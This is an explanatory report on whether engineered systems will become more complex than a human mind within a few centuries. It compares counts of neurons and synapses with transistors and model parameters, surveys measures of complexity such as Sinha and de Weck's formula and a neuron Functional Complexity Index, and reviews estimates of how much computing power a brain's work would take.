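# Will artificial systems become more complex than the human mind within the next few centuries?

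## What the question asks

Some writers on technology expect engineered systems, above all computers and the networks that join them, to become far more complex than a human mind within the next few centuries. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, wrote in *What Comes After Minds?* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, that within "the next 100 or 500 years" people will surely build things "many thousands of times more complex than a human mind". The post offers no calculation. Checking the forecast would first require deciding which measure of complexity to use, where one system ends and the next begins (the system boundary), and at what scale to count the parts (the level of description). Changing any of these choices can change whether a given brain or a given machine ranks as more complex.

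People who ask this question care partly about prediction. *Complex engineered systems* (Minai, Braha and Bar-Yam, 2006) describes power grids, markets and traffic networks that already "defy analytical understanding". They also care about control because of Ashby's law. As *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) restates it, an effective system needs at least as much complexity as the events around it that call for distinct responses. Some also wonder about minds. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly asks whether a planet-wide network of computers could become smart or even conscious.

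### Units

The brain's neurons are nerve cells that send brief electrical signals, and its synapses are the junctions through which one neuron affects another. A chip computes with transistors, microscopic switches that turn a current on or off. An AI model is in effect a very large formula that runs on chips, and its parameters are the numbers in the formula that are set during training. People often compare a parameter to a synapse because each helps determine how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

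Information is measured in bits. *Representations and information as a function of scale* (Bar-Yam, 2016) gives the usual definition, in which the number of bits in a message is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, so a choice among eight possibilities takes three bits. The quantities are large enough to write as powers of ten. For example, 10¹¹ is a 1 followed by eleven zeros, or a hundred billion. Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10¹⁴ is a thousand times 10¹¹.

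### The measure

Kelly concedes in his post that complexity is hard to measure, and he uses several measures to argue for the mind's complexity. He counts parts and links, and allows that a jumbo jet or a rainforest may come near a brain. He looks at what the parts do, and ranks living things above inert ones and smart things above dumb ones. He considers how hard a thing is to make. A stone hammer is easy, a car is harder, and a synthetic organism is harder still, while in 2008 nobody had come close to making a mind. Finally, he suggests that a brain can hold an abstract of the biosphere but the biosphere cannot hold an abstract of a mind. The forecast does not specify which of these quantities will grow, and a machine could pass the brain on one and fail on another.

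Specialists have largely given up on a single scale of complexity. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008), a primer on the field, no longer treats a single measure for all systems as a valid scientific target. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019) give the clearest reason in *Measuring complexity*, where they divide complexity into thirteen features. Five are conditions: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to the surroundings. The other eight are products that may arise from those conditions, among them memory, modularity and adaptive behaviour. A system counts as complex if it meets all five conditions and shows at least one product. Any actual measure captures only some aspect of this, and combining the thirteen features into one number would require deciding how much weight to give, say, memory relative to modularity. From an engineering perspective, *Complexity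 and Coupling* (2025) objects that most of the measures scientists use describe a system's physical make-up, whereas a designer needs to know about its functions.

The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd agree that it would take many quantities to capture everything people mean by "complexity", but they think effective complexity comes closest to ordinary usage. Effective complexity is the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. Their position is reasonable, but it is a judgement about usage, so a forecaster who prefers to count parts is not wrong to do so.

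Kelly's phrase "thousands of times" requires a scale of complexity with a unit and a zero, not just a ranking. *Concept and Definition of Complexity* (2008) distinguishes complexity as a quality, which a system has or lacks, from complexity as a quantity, as when someone calls a human more complex than a nematode worm. Kelly's phrase needs the quantity, but some definitions don't provide such a scale. *Five Questions on Complexity* favours a definition based on how distinct and how entangled the parts are, and notes that it gives only a partial order, in which one thing may be more complex than another, less complex, equally complex, "or simply incomparable".

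Human-level complexity means the score that one adult human brain, or its behaviour, gets on a stated measure, so each measure has its own human level. The forecast is still meaningful, because if machines came to exceed the brain on every serious measure, the choice among measures would no longer matter.

### The level of description

Measuring complexity by number of parts, for example, requires deciding what counts as a part. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, pointed out that most complex systems consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, and that where a scientist stops dividing them is somewhat arbitrary. An astronomer may treat a star as one unit, while a biologist may stop at the cell or the protein molecule.

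Take one human brain and one large AI chip, with very rough counts.

| Level | Brain | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Large divisions | Regions: a few hundred | Functional blocks: a few hundred |
| Working units | Neurons: about 10¹¹ | Transistors: 10¹¹ or somewhat more |
| Junctions | Synapses: about 10¹⁴ | Transistors again |
| Matter | Molecules: over 10²⁵ | Atoms: over 10²² |

Whether a chip or a brain has more parts depends on which parts are counted, so people can choose a count that favours either one. An AI chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell has about two hundred billion transistors, while a brain has fewer than a hundred billion neurons. But the brain has several hundred synapses for every transistor on the chip. Comparing transistors with neurons favours the chip, because a transistor is a switch and a neuron takes in signals from thousands of others. Nothing shows that one synapse is equivalent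 to one transistor either. Counting molecules does not help, because most of the molecules in a brain are water, and a two-litre bottle of water has more molecules than the brain does.

Kelly's own 2005 Wired article, *We Are the Web*, reaches opposite verdicts by counting different parts of the same web. It first treats web pages as neurons and hyperlinks as synapses, and estimates that the web has about a trillion links and the brain 100 times as many. It then counts a quintillion (10¹⁸) transistors in the connected computers and places the web beyond the brain.

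One alternative to choosing a single level of description is Bar-Yam's complexity profile, which measures how much information it takes to describe a system at each scale, from coarse to fine. For a gas in a jar, the profile is low at the coarse end, where temperature, pressure and volume describe nearly everything, and enormous at the fine end, where every molecule has its own position and speed. A profile represents complexity more faithfully than a single number, but it may not settle which system is more complex overall, because the brain could be more complex at one scale and the machine at another.

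### The system boundary

The comparison depends on what counts as one system. A single chip may have fewer transistors than a brain has synapses, but chips rarely work alone. A large AI data centre has a hundred thousand chips or more, with some 10¹⁶ transistors in total, a hundred times the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. By Kelly's 2005 figure, the whole internet had ten thousand times as many transistors as a brain has synapses. But eight billion human brains together have nearly 10²⁴ synapses, almost a million times the 2005 internet's transistor count. In *Infoporn*, Kelly (2008) expected the world's connected computers to match the processing power of all human brains together by 2040.

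His *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* counts a device as part of this planetary machine if it is on the internet and communicating. A laptop leaves the machine during a flight and rejoins when it reconnects on the ground. The rule is clear, but the system it defines changes size by the minute, and most of its parts have little to do with one another. *Infoporn* also counts people as parts, since they program the machine and feed it. That makes the forecast trivially true already, because billions of human minds have more parts than one. An artificial system is better defined as something that people or their machines have made, with parts that work together, excluding its users.

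Simon's work suggests a less arbitrary way to draw a system's boundary. He argued that in most complex systems, links within a component are stronger than links between components. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after some hours each room settles to nearly one temperature, but the rooms still differ from each other. After some days the whole building is nearly even. The rooms therefore behave as separate systems over hours but as a single system over days.

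By this test, the skull is a good boundary. Neurons act on each other within thousandths of a second across a vast number of junctions, while two people in conversation exchange far less information. Chips that train one AI model together also exchange results constantly, while two phones on opposite sides of the world mostly do not. The closest counterpart to one brain is therefore one connected machine, meaning a set of chips that exchange data heavily while they work on shared tasks. In 2026, the standard example is a data centre. The internet is much more loosely connected. The boundary between machines is not perfectly sharp, since faster cables between two data centres would gradually turn them into one machine.

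A simpler reason to compare one brain with one connected machine by default is that Kelly's sentence has "a human mind" in the singular. Comparing all brains with all machines is also fair, but that compares two civilisations, and the answer would not show whether a single machine had become more complex than the person trying to understand it.

### Size, complication and intelligence

Size alone is a poor guide to complexity. Kelly remarks that a brain may have no more cells than a watermelon. In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Weaver (1948) made the point with billiard balls. Classical mechanics can predict the motion of one ball easily and of two or three with more trouble, but ten or fifteen are unmanageable in practice. With millions of balls the problem becomes easier again, because statistics can give the average number of impacts per second without following any single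 ball. This method works only if the balls move irregularly, and it fails if they are lined up and all move in parallel. Weaver called the irregular case disorganised complexity. He contrasted it with organised complexity, where many factors depend on each other in ways that averages miss, as in a living cell or an economy.

Gell-Mann (2001), in *Simplicity and Complexity*, considers it an abuse of language to call a thing complex merely because it has many parts, when those parts are as alike as the ions in a crystal. The objection applies to computer hardware, which repeats a small number of designs billions of times, but it applies less to the contents of memory, which need not repeat.

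Engineers also distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. Adcock, Sillitto and Sheard, in *Complexity*, an article in a handbook of systems engineering, give a watch as an example of a complicated system. Its many parts work together in fixed relations, and it stops if someone removes a key piece or takes it outside the conditions its maker intended. A complex system, by contrast, has parts that adapt. For these engineers, complexity measures how hard it is to understand what a system will do, or what will follow from changing it, and they accept that some of this difficulty lies with the observer. The observer's share of the brain's complexity would therefore shrink as neuroscience advanced, even if brains stayed the same.

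Intelligence is also different from complexity. A rainforest is enormously complex but cannot solve equations. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but hardly anyone would call the phone more complex than the champion. So the skill of current AI models does not settle the question by itself, although it counts directly if the measure is complexity of behaviour. Kelly's forecast is about complexity, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines would reach human-level intelligence within centuries.

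### How much, and by when

"Many times" and "a few centuries" are also vague, so this report takes the first to mean at least tenfold and the second to mean 100 to 400 years, which puts the deadline between 2126 and 2426. Tenfold is far below Kelly's "many thousands", but it is large enough that a modest error in counting synapses or transistors could not produce it. A machine that reaches tenfold before 2126 also counts.

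The exact factor matters less than it may seem, provided growth continues. Suppose a machine matches one human brain on some measure and its score then doubles every two years, roughly the pace at which transistor counts on chips rose for decades. It would be ten times ahead in under seven years and ten thousand times ahead in under twenty-seven. Comparing it with all eight billion human brains combined would add about sixty-six years to either figure, keeping even the longer total under a century. If the doubling stops soon after the machine matches one brain, it may not be ten times ahead even after four hundred years.

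## Counting parts and connections

The most direct way to measure complexity is to count a system's parts and the links between them, as Kelly did with web pages and hyperlinks. For brains and machines, the counts are better supported than the assumption that a part of one is equal to a part of the other.

### Neurons and synapses

Most papers put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion. The number comes from a method of counting cells in bulk, described in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent to free the cell nuclei, stir the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and count those in small samples under a microscope. They then stain a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons to measure what share of the cells are neurons.

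The figure of 86 billion neurons is an average over four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reconstructs the individual counts as running from 79 to 95 billion. He calculates that, with so few brains, the population average can only be placed between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considers differences in age, sex, brain weight and laboratory practice, but finds no clear explanation for the gap. The gap matters little here, because 99 is only 1.6 times 61 and the forecast concerns factors of ten or more.

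Neurons are also spread very unevenly. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts only 16 billion of them, 19% of the total, in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), by the research project AI Impacts, notes that each granule cell has only a handful of synapses. The brain has about as many other cells as it has neurons, and most of these are glia, which support the neurons. Glia signal over seconds rather than thousandths of a second, so AI Impacts doubts that they do much of the brain's computing.

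*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimates an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. Researchers used an electron microscope to count the synapses in small samples from the brains of five young men, then multiplied the density by the volume of the neocortex. Nobody has a comparable count for the rest of the brain, so AI Impacts scales up a slightly lower cortical figure, 140 trillion. The neocortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. The whole brain might therefore have 1.3 times as many synapses as the cortex if synapses are proportional to volume, or 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use. That gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion.

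### What the maps found

Two recent projects each traced the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of cortex. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach the diseased tissue beneath it. The researchers cut it into 5,019 slices, photographed each one with an electron microscope, and used software to trace the cells from slice to slice. The sample has 57,180 cells, of which 16,087 are neurons. The software detected just under 150 million synapses. Manual checks showed that it had missed 11% of the excitatory ones, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. It had also marked some that did not exist. The corrected estimate is 153 million.

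In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) did the same for a mouse, as part of the MICrONS project. They first recorded about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched video clips, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Their map has more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, and they have separated 84,035 neurons from their neighbours. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex therefore has more cells and more synapses than a cubic millimetre of human cortex. The human neurons seem to have more synapses each, about 9,500 compared with 4,000 in the part of the mouse map where the neurons have been separated. Both averages are rough, because many of the synapses belong to neurons whose cell bodies lie outside the sample.

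The human map also casts some doubt on the whole-brain total. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* cites a density of 490 million synapses per cubic millimetre for one layer of the same fold of cortex as the map, over three times the map's figure. Some of the difference may arise because the map includes a strip of white matter, which has few synapses. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a computer simulation, uses 660 million throughout the cortex. The cortex has roughly half a million cubic millimetres of grey matter, so these three densities imply about 70 to 330 trillion cortical synapses. The range of 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain is a reasonable working estimate, but it could be off by a factor of two or more.

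### The machines of 2026

Chipmakers know their transistor counts far better. According to Jacobs in *The microchip era may be ending*, the equipment that prints circuits can cover only about 800 square millimetres at a time, and Nvidia's Blackwell processors have up to 208 billion transistors each. The American company Cerebras gets around the limit by making a whole silicon wafer into one chip. Its *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* describes the WSE-3 Turbo as the largest AI chip ever built, with 4 trillion transistors in 900,000 cores, the small processors that do the arithmetic.

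Hilotin, in *Is this the 'Nvidia killer'?*, reports 555,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, by January 2026. If each had 208 billion transistors, the total would be 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Some of the processors are older, and Nvidia's H100 has only about 80 billion transistors, so the true figure may be nearer 4 × 10¹⁶. Both estimates leave out memory chips, which use about one transistor per bit and would raise the total several times over.

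The leading American companies no longer publish the sizes of their models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the largest models whose size is known. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026) reports that it has about 3 trillion parameters and that Cerebras runs it on 59 wafers. Those wafers have about 80 transistors for every parameter, so transistor counts and parameter counts are not interchangeable.

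Neuromorphic machines imitate the brain more closely, with circuits that act as neurons and send each other brief pulses. *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design* (Ganesh, 2020) traces the term to the engineer Carver Mead in 1990 and notes that people now use it for many different designs. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, supports up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion artificial synapses. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has over 2 billion artificial neurons and more than 100 billion synapses.

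| Brain | Machine | Which has more |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons: 61 to 99 billion | Transistors on the largest chip: 4 trillion | Machine, by 40 to 65 times |
| Synapses: 180 to 320 trillion | Transistors on the largest chip: 4 trillion | Brain, by 45 to 80 times |
| Synapses: 180 to 320 trillion | Transistors in a large data centre: 44,000 to 115,000 trillion | Machine, by 140 to 640 times |
| Synapses: 180 to 320 trillion | Parameters in a very large model: 3 trillion | Brain, by 60 to 110 times |
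| Neurons: 61 to 99 billion | Neurons on a neuromorphic machine: 2 billion | Brain, by 30 to 50 times |
| Synapses: 180 to 320 trillion | Synapses on a neuromorphic machine: 128 billion | Brain, by 1,400 to 2,500 times |

Machines lead in two rows, both of which count transistors. The brain leads in every row where the machine's part is meant to do the job of the brain's part. No likely error in the synapse count would change which one leads in any row.

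The brain leads in parameters more because of what companies have chosen to build than because of what their hardware could hold. SnipVote describes a version of Kimi K3 that stores each parameter in 4 bits. At that size, one H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, could hold 160 billion parameters, and 2,000 H100s could hold one parameter for every synapse in the brain, even by the highest estimate. Colossus has over 200 times that many chips. Training such a model to do anything useful would be much harder than storing it.

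### Are the parts comparable?

Gell-Mann's objection to counting identical parts makes a large difference for Cerebras's chip. Its 900,000 cores share one design, and each has about 4.4 million transistors. Counting only distinct parts would give the chip a score in the millions rather than the trillions, and a building full of such chips would score hardly more than a single chip. The brain also has repeated parts, especially its tens of billions of granule cells, but they are much less alike than the chip's cores, and each neuron connects to its own set of other neurons.

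Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes the neuroscientist Christof Koch's attempt to quantify how differences between parts add to a system's complexity. It matters which parts of a brain interact, whereas the atoms of an ideal gas are interchangeable. Koch therefore counts the ways to divide a set of different parts into groups. Three parts can be grouped in five ways: all apart, all together, or any of the three pairs with the remaining part alone. Ten parts can be grouped in 115,975 ways. If the ten were identical, only the sizes of the groups would matter, and there would be 42 ways.

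The count is too high, because a typical neuron connects to at most some thousands of others and most of the possible groupings never occur. Koch also accepts that modules reduce the number. Splitting the ten parts into two modules of five leaves 52 groupings to examine inside each module and 2 between them, or 106 in all. Chip designers work in modules largely for this reason. The brain probably has modules too, but nobody yet knows what they are or how many it has.

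Neurons also have far more connections than transistors do. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives an average of 7,000 per neuron in the neocortex. A single pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the cortex, can form about 30,000, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. AI Impacts cites up to 200,000 for the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. A transistor has three main terminals and typically drives only a few others. The brain's synapse total already includes these connections, so they don't add to its score, but having more connections per part shortens the path between parts. If connections never overlapped, a signal that passed from each neuron to 7,000 others could reach every neuron in the brain in three steps, while one that passed from each transistor to three others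 would need 27 steps to cover Cerebras's chip. Connections in real networks do overlap, so both figures are minimums. Machines partly make up for their sparse wiring by sharing it, since any chip in a data centre can send a message to any other over the same cables.

Some pairs of neurons are joined by more than one synapse, so the brain has slightly fewer linked pairs than synapses. In the human map, 96.5% of the connections from one cell to another consist of a single synapse, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues found one pair of neurons joined by 53.

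The brain's connections change with use, whereas the wires between a chip's transistors are fixed at the factory and anything a computer learns is stored as data. A model's parameters change mostly during training. Ganesh gives the standard rule, by which each training step shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model, but a brain keeps changing for life. Counting parts at a single moment does not capture this difference. It is a difference of practice more than of principle, and Ganesh notes that some neuromorphic hardware already learns on the chip.

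The brain also has more kinds of parts than a chip or an AI model. Transistors on ordinary chips come in two basic types, with some variation in size and speed. The artificial neurons in an AI model are nearly uniform. They descend from a 1943 proposal to treat each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) contrasts this simplicity with the diversity of real cells. Bae and colleagues sort the mouse's excitatory neurons into about nine classes, and its inhibitory neurons include basket, bipolar, chandelier and Martinotti cells. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found a new group of directionally oriented neurons in the deep layers, and could not easily classify 5% of their neurons, mostly because the cells were cut off in the sample. The total number of kinds depends on how finely one sorts them, for chips as well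 as brains, because engineers combine the two types of transistor into many different circuits.

### Sinha and de Weck's measure

Engineers face a version of this problem when they compare designs. Sinha and de Weck (2013), in *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems*, offer a formula that takes in the parts, the links and the pattern of the links:

C = C₁ + C₂ × C₃

C₁ is the sum of the components' complexity scores, which range from 0 to 5. Experts can assign a score directly or derive it from the maturity of the component's technology, with 0 for the most mature and 5 for the least.

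C₂ is the sum of the complexities of the interfaces, the places where two components connect. An interface scores higher if the components are complex, or if the connection does several jobs, such as bearing a load and carrying a control signal. Sinha and de Weck suggest scoring each interface between 0 and 1.

C₃ measures the topology, or pattern of connections. It starts from a table with one row and one column for each component, and a 1 wherever two components connect. Any such table is a weighted sum of very simple patterns. The weights are called singular values, and their sum is the graph energy. C₃ is the graph energy divided by the number of components. A network in which everything connects to one hub has a lower graph energy than a more distributed network, because a few simple patterns are enough to reproduce its table.

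The worked example is a small fluid system with a controller, pump, valve, filter and motor. Its graph energy is 5.6. If every component and connection scores 1, C₁ is 5, C₂ is 10 (the sum counts each connection from both ends) and C₃ is 5.6 ÷ 5 = 1.12. The total is 5 + 10 × 1.12 = 16.2. With more realistic scores, such as 5 for the controller and 1 for the valve, C₁ and C₂ both become 12 and the total rises to 25.4.

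Sinha and de Weck show the effect of topology with two networks, each with seven parts and six links. One is a hub with six spokes, and the other is a tree whose top part has two branches with two parts below each. Counting parts and links cannot distinguish them, but the hub has a graph energy of 4.9 and the tree 6.83. With every score set at 1, the hub's complexity is 15.4 and the tree's is 18.7, about a fifth higher.

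Sinha and de Weck then compared two jet engines. The turbine drives the fan directly in the older engine and through a gearbox in the newer one. They had engineers who had worked on the engines score the components for complexity, but for lack of data they treated all the connections as equally complex.

| | Older engine | Geared engine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 69 | 73 | +6% |
| Connections | 269 | 361 | +34% |
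| Graph energy | 104.4 | 123.3 | +18% |
| Structural complexity | 548 | 767 | +40% |

The number of parts barely changed, but complexity rose by 40%. If each connection is given a score of 1, over nine-tenths of the increase came from the connections and their pattern. The geared engine also cost much more to develop, and Sinha and de Weck believe its complexity was one of the main reasons. A comparison of two engines cannot establish that, but it does show that counting parts alone can miss a large increase in complexity.

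### Applying it to a brain

Scoring the brain properly would require a table of connections for all its neurons, which is a long way off. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* puts the human sample at a millionth of a brain, and the images alone take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes). Correcting the software's mistakes is slower still. Bae and colleagues report 100 to 1,000 corrections for each axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, and a full-time worker makes 400 to 600 corrections per week. At that pace, correcting the map of a whole human brain would take roughly 300 million to 4 billion years of labour. Better software will greatly reduce this, and the MICrONS team already makes some of its corrections automatically.

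C₃ can be roughly estimated without the map. In a large network wired at random, it is about 0.85 times the square root of the average number of links per part. The brain averages 2,100 to 3,700 synapses per neuron, so its C₃ would be roughly 40 to 50. For transistors that each drive three others, it would be about 1.5. With every part and link scored at 1, the brain would score several hundred times higher than Cerebras's chip, and a data centre the size of Colossus would score ten to a hundred times higher than the brain. Neither network is really random, so only the rough size of these figures is meaningful.

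Repetition also accounts for much of the data centre's higher score. Under this formula, two identical, unconnected engines score exactly twice as much as one, so each of half a million identical chips adds its full value.

Scoring every part at 1 is hard to defend as well. If technological maturity sets the scores, a transistor gets 0, because factories have mass-produced transistors for decades, and a neuron gets 5, because nobody can build one. Sinha and de Weck's rule for interfaces multiplies the scores of the two components and does not allow zeros, so the data centre would have no valid score at the level of transistors. The scale suits a company deciding which engine will be harder to develop. Comparing a brain with a data centre would require scoring neurons and transistors by what they do, and the brain would match the data centre if one synapse counted as much as ten to a hundred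 links between transistors.

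## How much machinery it takes to reproduce what neurons do

One way to measure the complexity of a neuron, or any other part, is to find the smallest artificial device that responds to every input as the part would. Imitating a light switch takes almost no machinery, and imitating a thermostat takes little more than a comparison between two temperatures. This method allows neurons and chips to be compared on the same scale, because engineers can count the arithmetic the device performs. It leaves out anything inside a cell that never affects the signals the cell sends.

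### Imitating one neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained an artificial neural network to predict, for each millisecond, whether a simulated neuron would fire. The simulation models a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. It divides the cell's dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, into hundreds of short segments and calculates the voltage in each from moment to moment. The researchers sent random signals to the simulated synapses, recorded when the cell fired, and trained the network on those signals and recordings.

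Such a network consists of simple units, called artificial neurons, arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Matching the simulated cell closely took five to eight layers of 128 units each, or roughly 600 to 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron. At that ratio, the largest neuromorphic machines, with about two billion artificial neurons, would be equivalent to only two or three million biological ones, and the human brain has tens of thousands of times as many.

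Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. These proteins at the synapses pass much more current when the dendrite around them is already active, so inputs that arrive close together strengthen each other instead of just adding up. When the researchers took these receptors out of the simulation, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough to reproduce the neuron, so without them a neuron is not far from the simple units in an AI model.

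Five to eight layers is an upper limit on the machinery needed. A network of that size is sufficient, but a better design might do the same job with less.

### The Functional Complexity Index

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues reversed the method in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (preprint 2025, published in PNAS in 2026). They kept the network the same size for every neuron and measured how well it imitated each one, so a worse imitation indicates a more complex neuron.

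The team built computer models of 24 pyramidal neurons, 12 human and 12 rat, from the reconstructed shapes of real cells at several depths in the cortex. They ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each, with random input adjusted so that every cell fired about once a second. They then trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict each cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends when it fires.

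They scored the predictions by a standard measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the network gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The Functional Complexity Index (FCI) is then:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator is always 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the Hugging Face page where the team shares its trained networks, lists a human neuron with an AUC of 0.99277. That is 0.00723 short of 1. Multiplying the shortfall by 1,000 gives 7.23, the logarithm of 7.23 is 0.86, and dividing by 2 gives an index of 0.43. A rat neuron from the same depth has an AUC of 0.99763 and an index of 0.19.

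The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. The lowest human score, 0.31, was above the highest rat score, 0.25. The most complex human cells were in layers 2 and 3, which are near the surface of the cortex and unusually thick in humans. In rats, cells in the deeper layer 5 scored highest.

Both the shape of the cells and their synapses contributed. Of 58 measurements of shape, the total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index and accounted for 74% of its variation. The number of branches that split again accounted for only 29%. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest that a large tree lets distant branches process their inputs semi-independently. When they gave all 24 cells rat synapses, the gap between the species narrowed but did not close. Human synapses raised the scores of both rat-shaped and human-shaped cells. They pass more current than rat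 synapses, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage, but either change alone raised the scores only slightly.

The researchers improved the fit by combining measurements, reaching 88% with four of them and 100% with 23. The 100% figure is uninformative because a formula with 23 adjustable weights and a constant can fit almost any 24 scores exactly. Even the set of four is doubtful, since they chose it from hundreds of thousands of possible sets. The link with dendrite area is much more reliable.

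### What the index can't show

The scores rank neurons by complexity but don't measure how many times more complex one is than another, because the zero point is a convention and the scale is logarithmic. When the averages are converted back, they show that the network ranked a pair of milliseconds wrongly about 0.6% of the time for human cells and 0.3% for rat cells. Even at these rates, the network can still miss some spikes and predict others that never come, because only about one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike.

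The scores also depend on the network and on the random numbers used to start its training. Aizenbud and colleagues repeated some of the tests with networks of two and seven layers and found nearly the same ranking. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by the same group, finds a human cell harder to imitate than a rat cell at every network depth. But on Hugging Face, the scores for a single rat neuron range from 0.25 to 0.31 depending only on those random numbers. The published index is the lowest of three such scores.

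A more basic limit is that the researchers compared one model with another, not with a living neuron. The simulated dendrites lack the sodium and calcium channels that help real dendrites amplify signals, because few models of those channels have been checked against human tissue. Adding these channels could change the scores and would probably make the cells harder to imitate.

Something can also be hard to learn without being complex. A circuit of tens of thousands of transistors can encrypt a message so well that a network trained on its inputs and outputs would do no better than guessing. By the FCI's logic, the circuit would be extremely complex, even though a small device can reproduce what it does.

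A complicated response doesn't have to be useful, either. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports a suggestion that human thinking may depend more on the sophistication of single cells than on their number. The experiment did not test this. Random input shows what a neuron could respond to, and thought might depend on only a small part of that. To settle this, researchers would need to replace detailed neurons with simpler ones in a working network and see which abilities disappeared.

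### Computing power for a whole brain

Early estimates of the brain's computing power were simple multiplications. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He judged that a computer performing 10⁹ calculations per second could detect edges and motion as well as a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

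Carlsmith (2020) made a much more thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate an amount of computing that would be enough to perform any mental task a brain can perform.

The method Carlsmith trusts most adds up the computation needed to reproduce the work of the brain's parts. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and assumes that each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, which means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each crossing, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for determining when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires, which gives the same range. He expects learning to fit within that range too, since many of the changes involved are slow.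 He assumes that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, add comparatively little.

His second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. Scaling Moravec's retina figure in several plausible ways gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But the retina does more than find edges; for example, it also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Neural networks that predict its actual signals need far more computing, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Scaling up from the visual cortex gives a lower estimate. An efficient image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures per second, and the visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex only labelled pictures, a whole brain would need just 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. It does much more, so the true figure should be higher, but nobody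 knows by how much.

The third method sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy use. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming how many erasures correspond to one operation, and Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight. The fourth method, which he only sketches, compares how much information brains and computers move around.

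Assuming the right software, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

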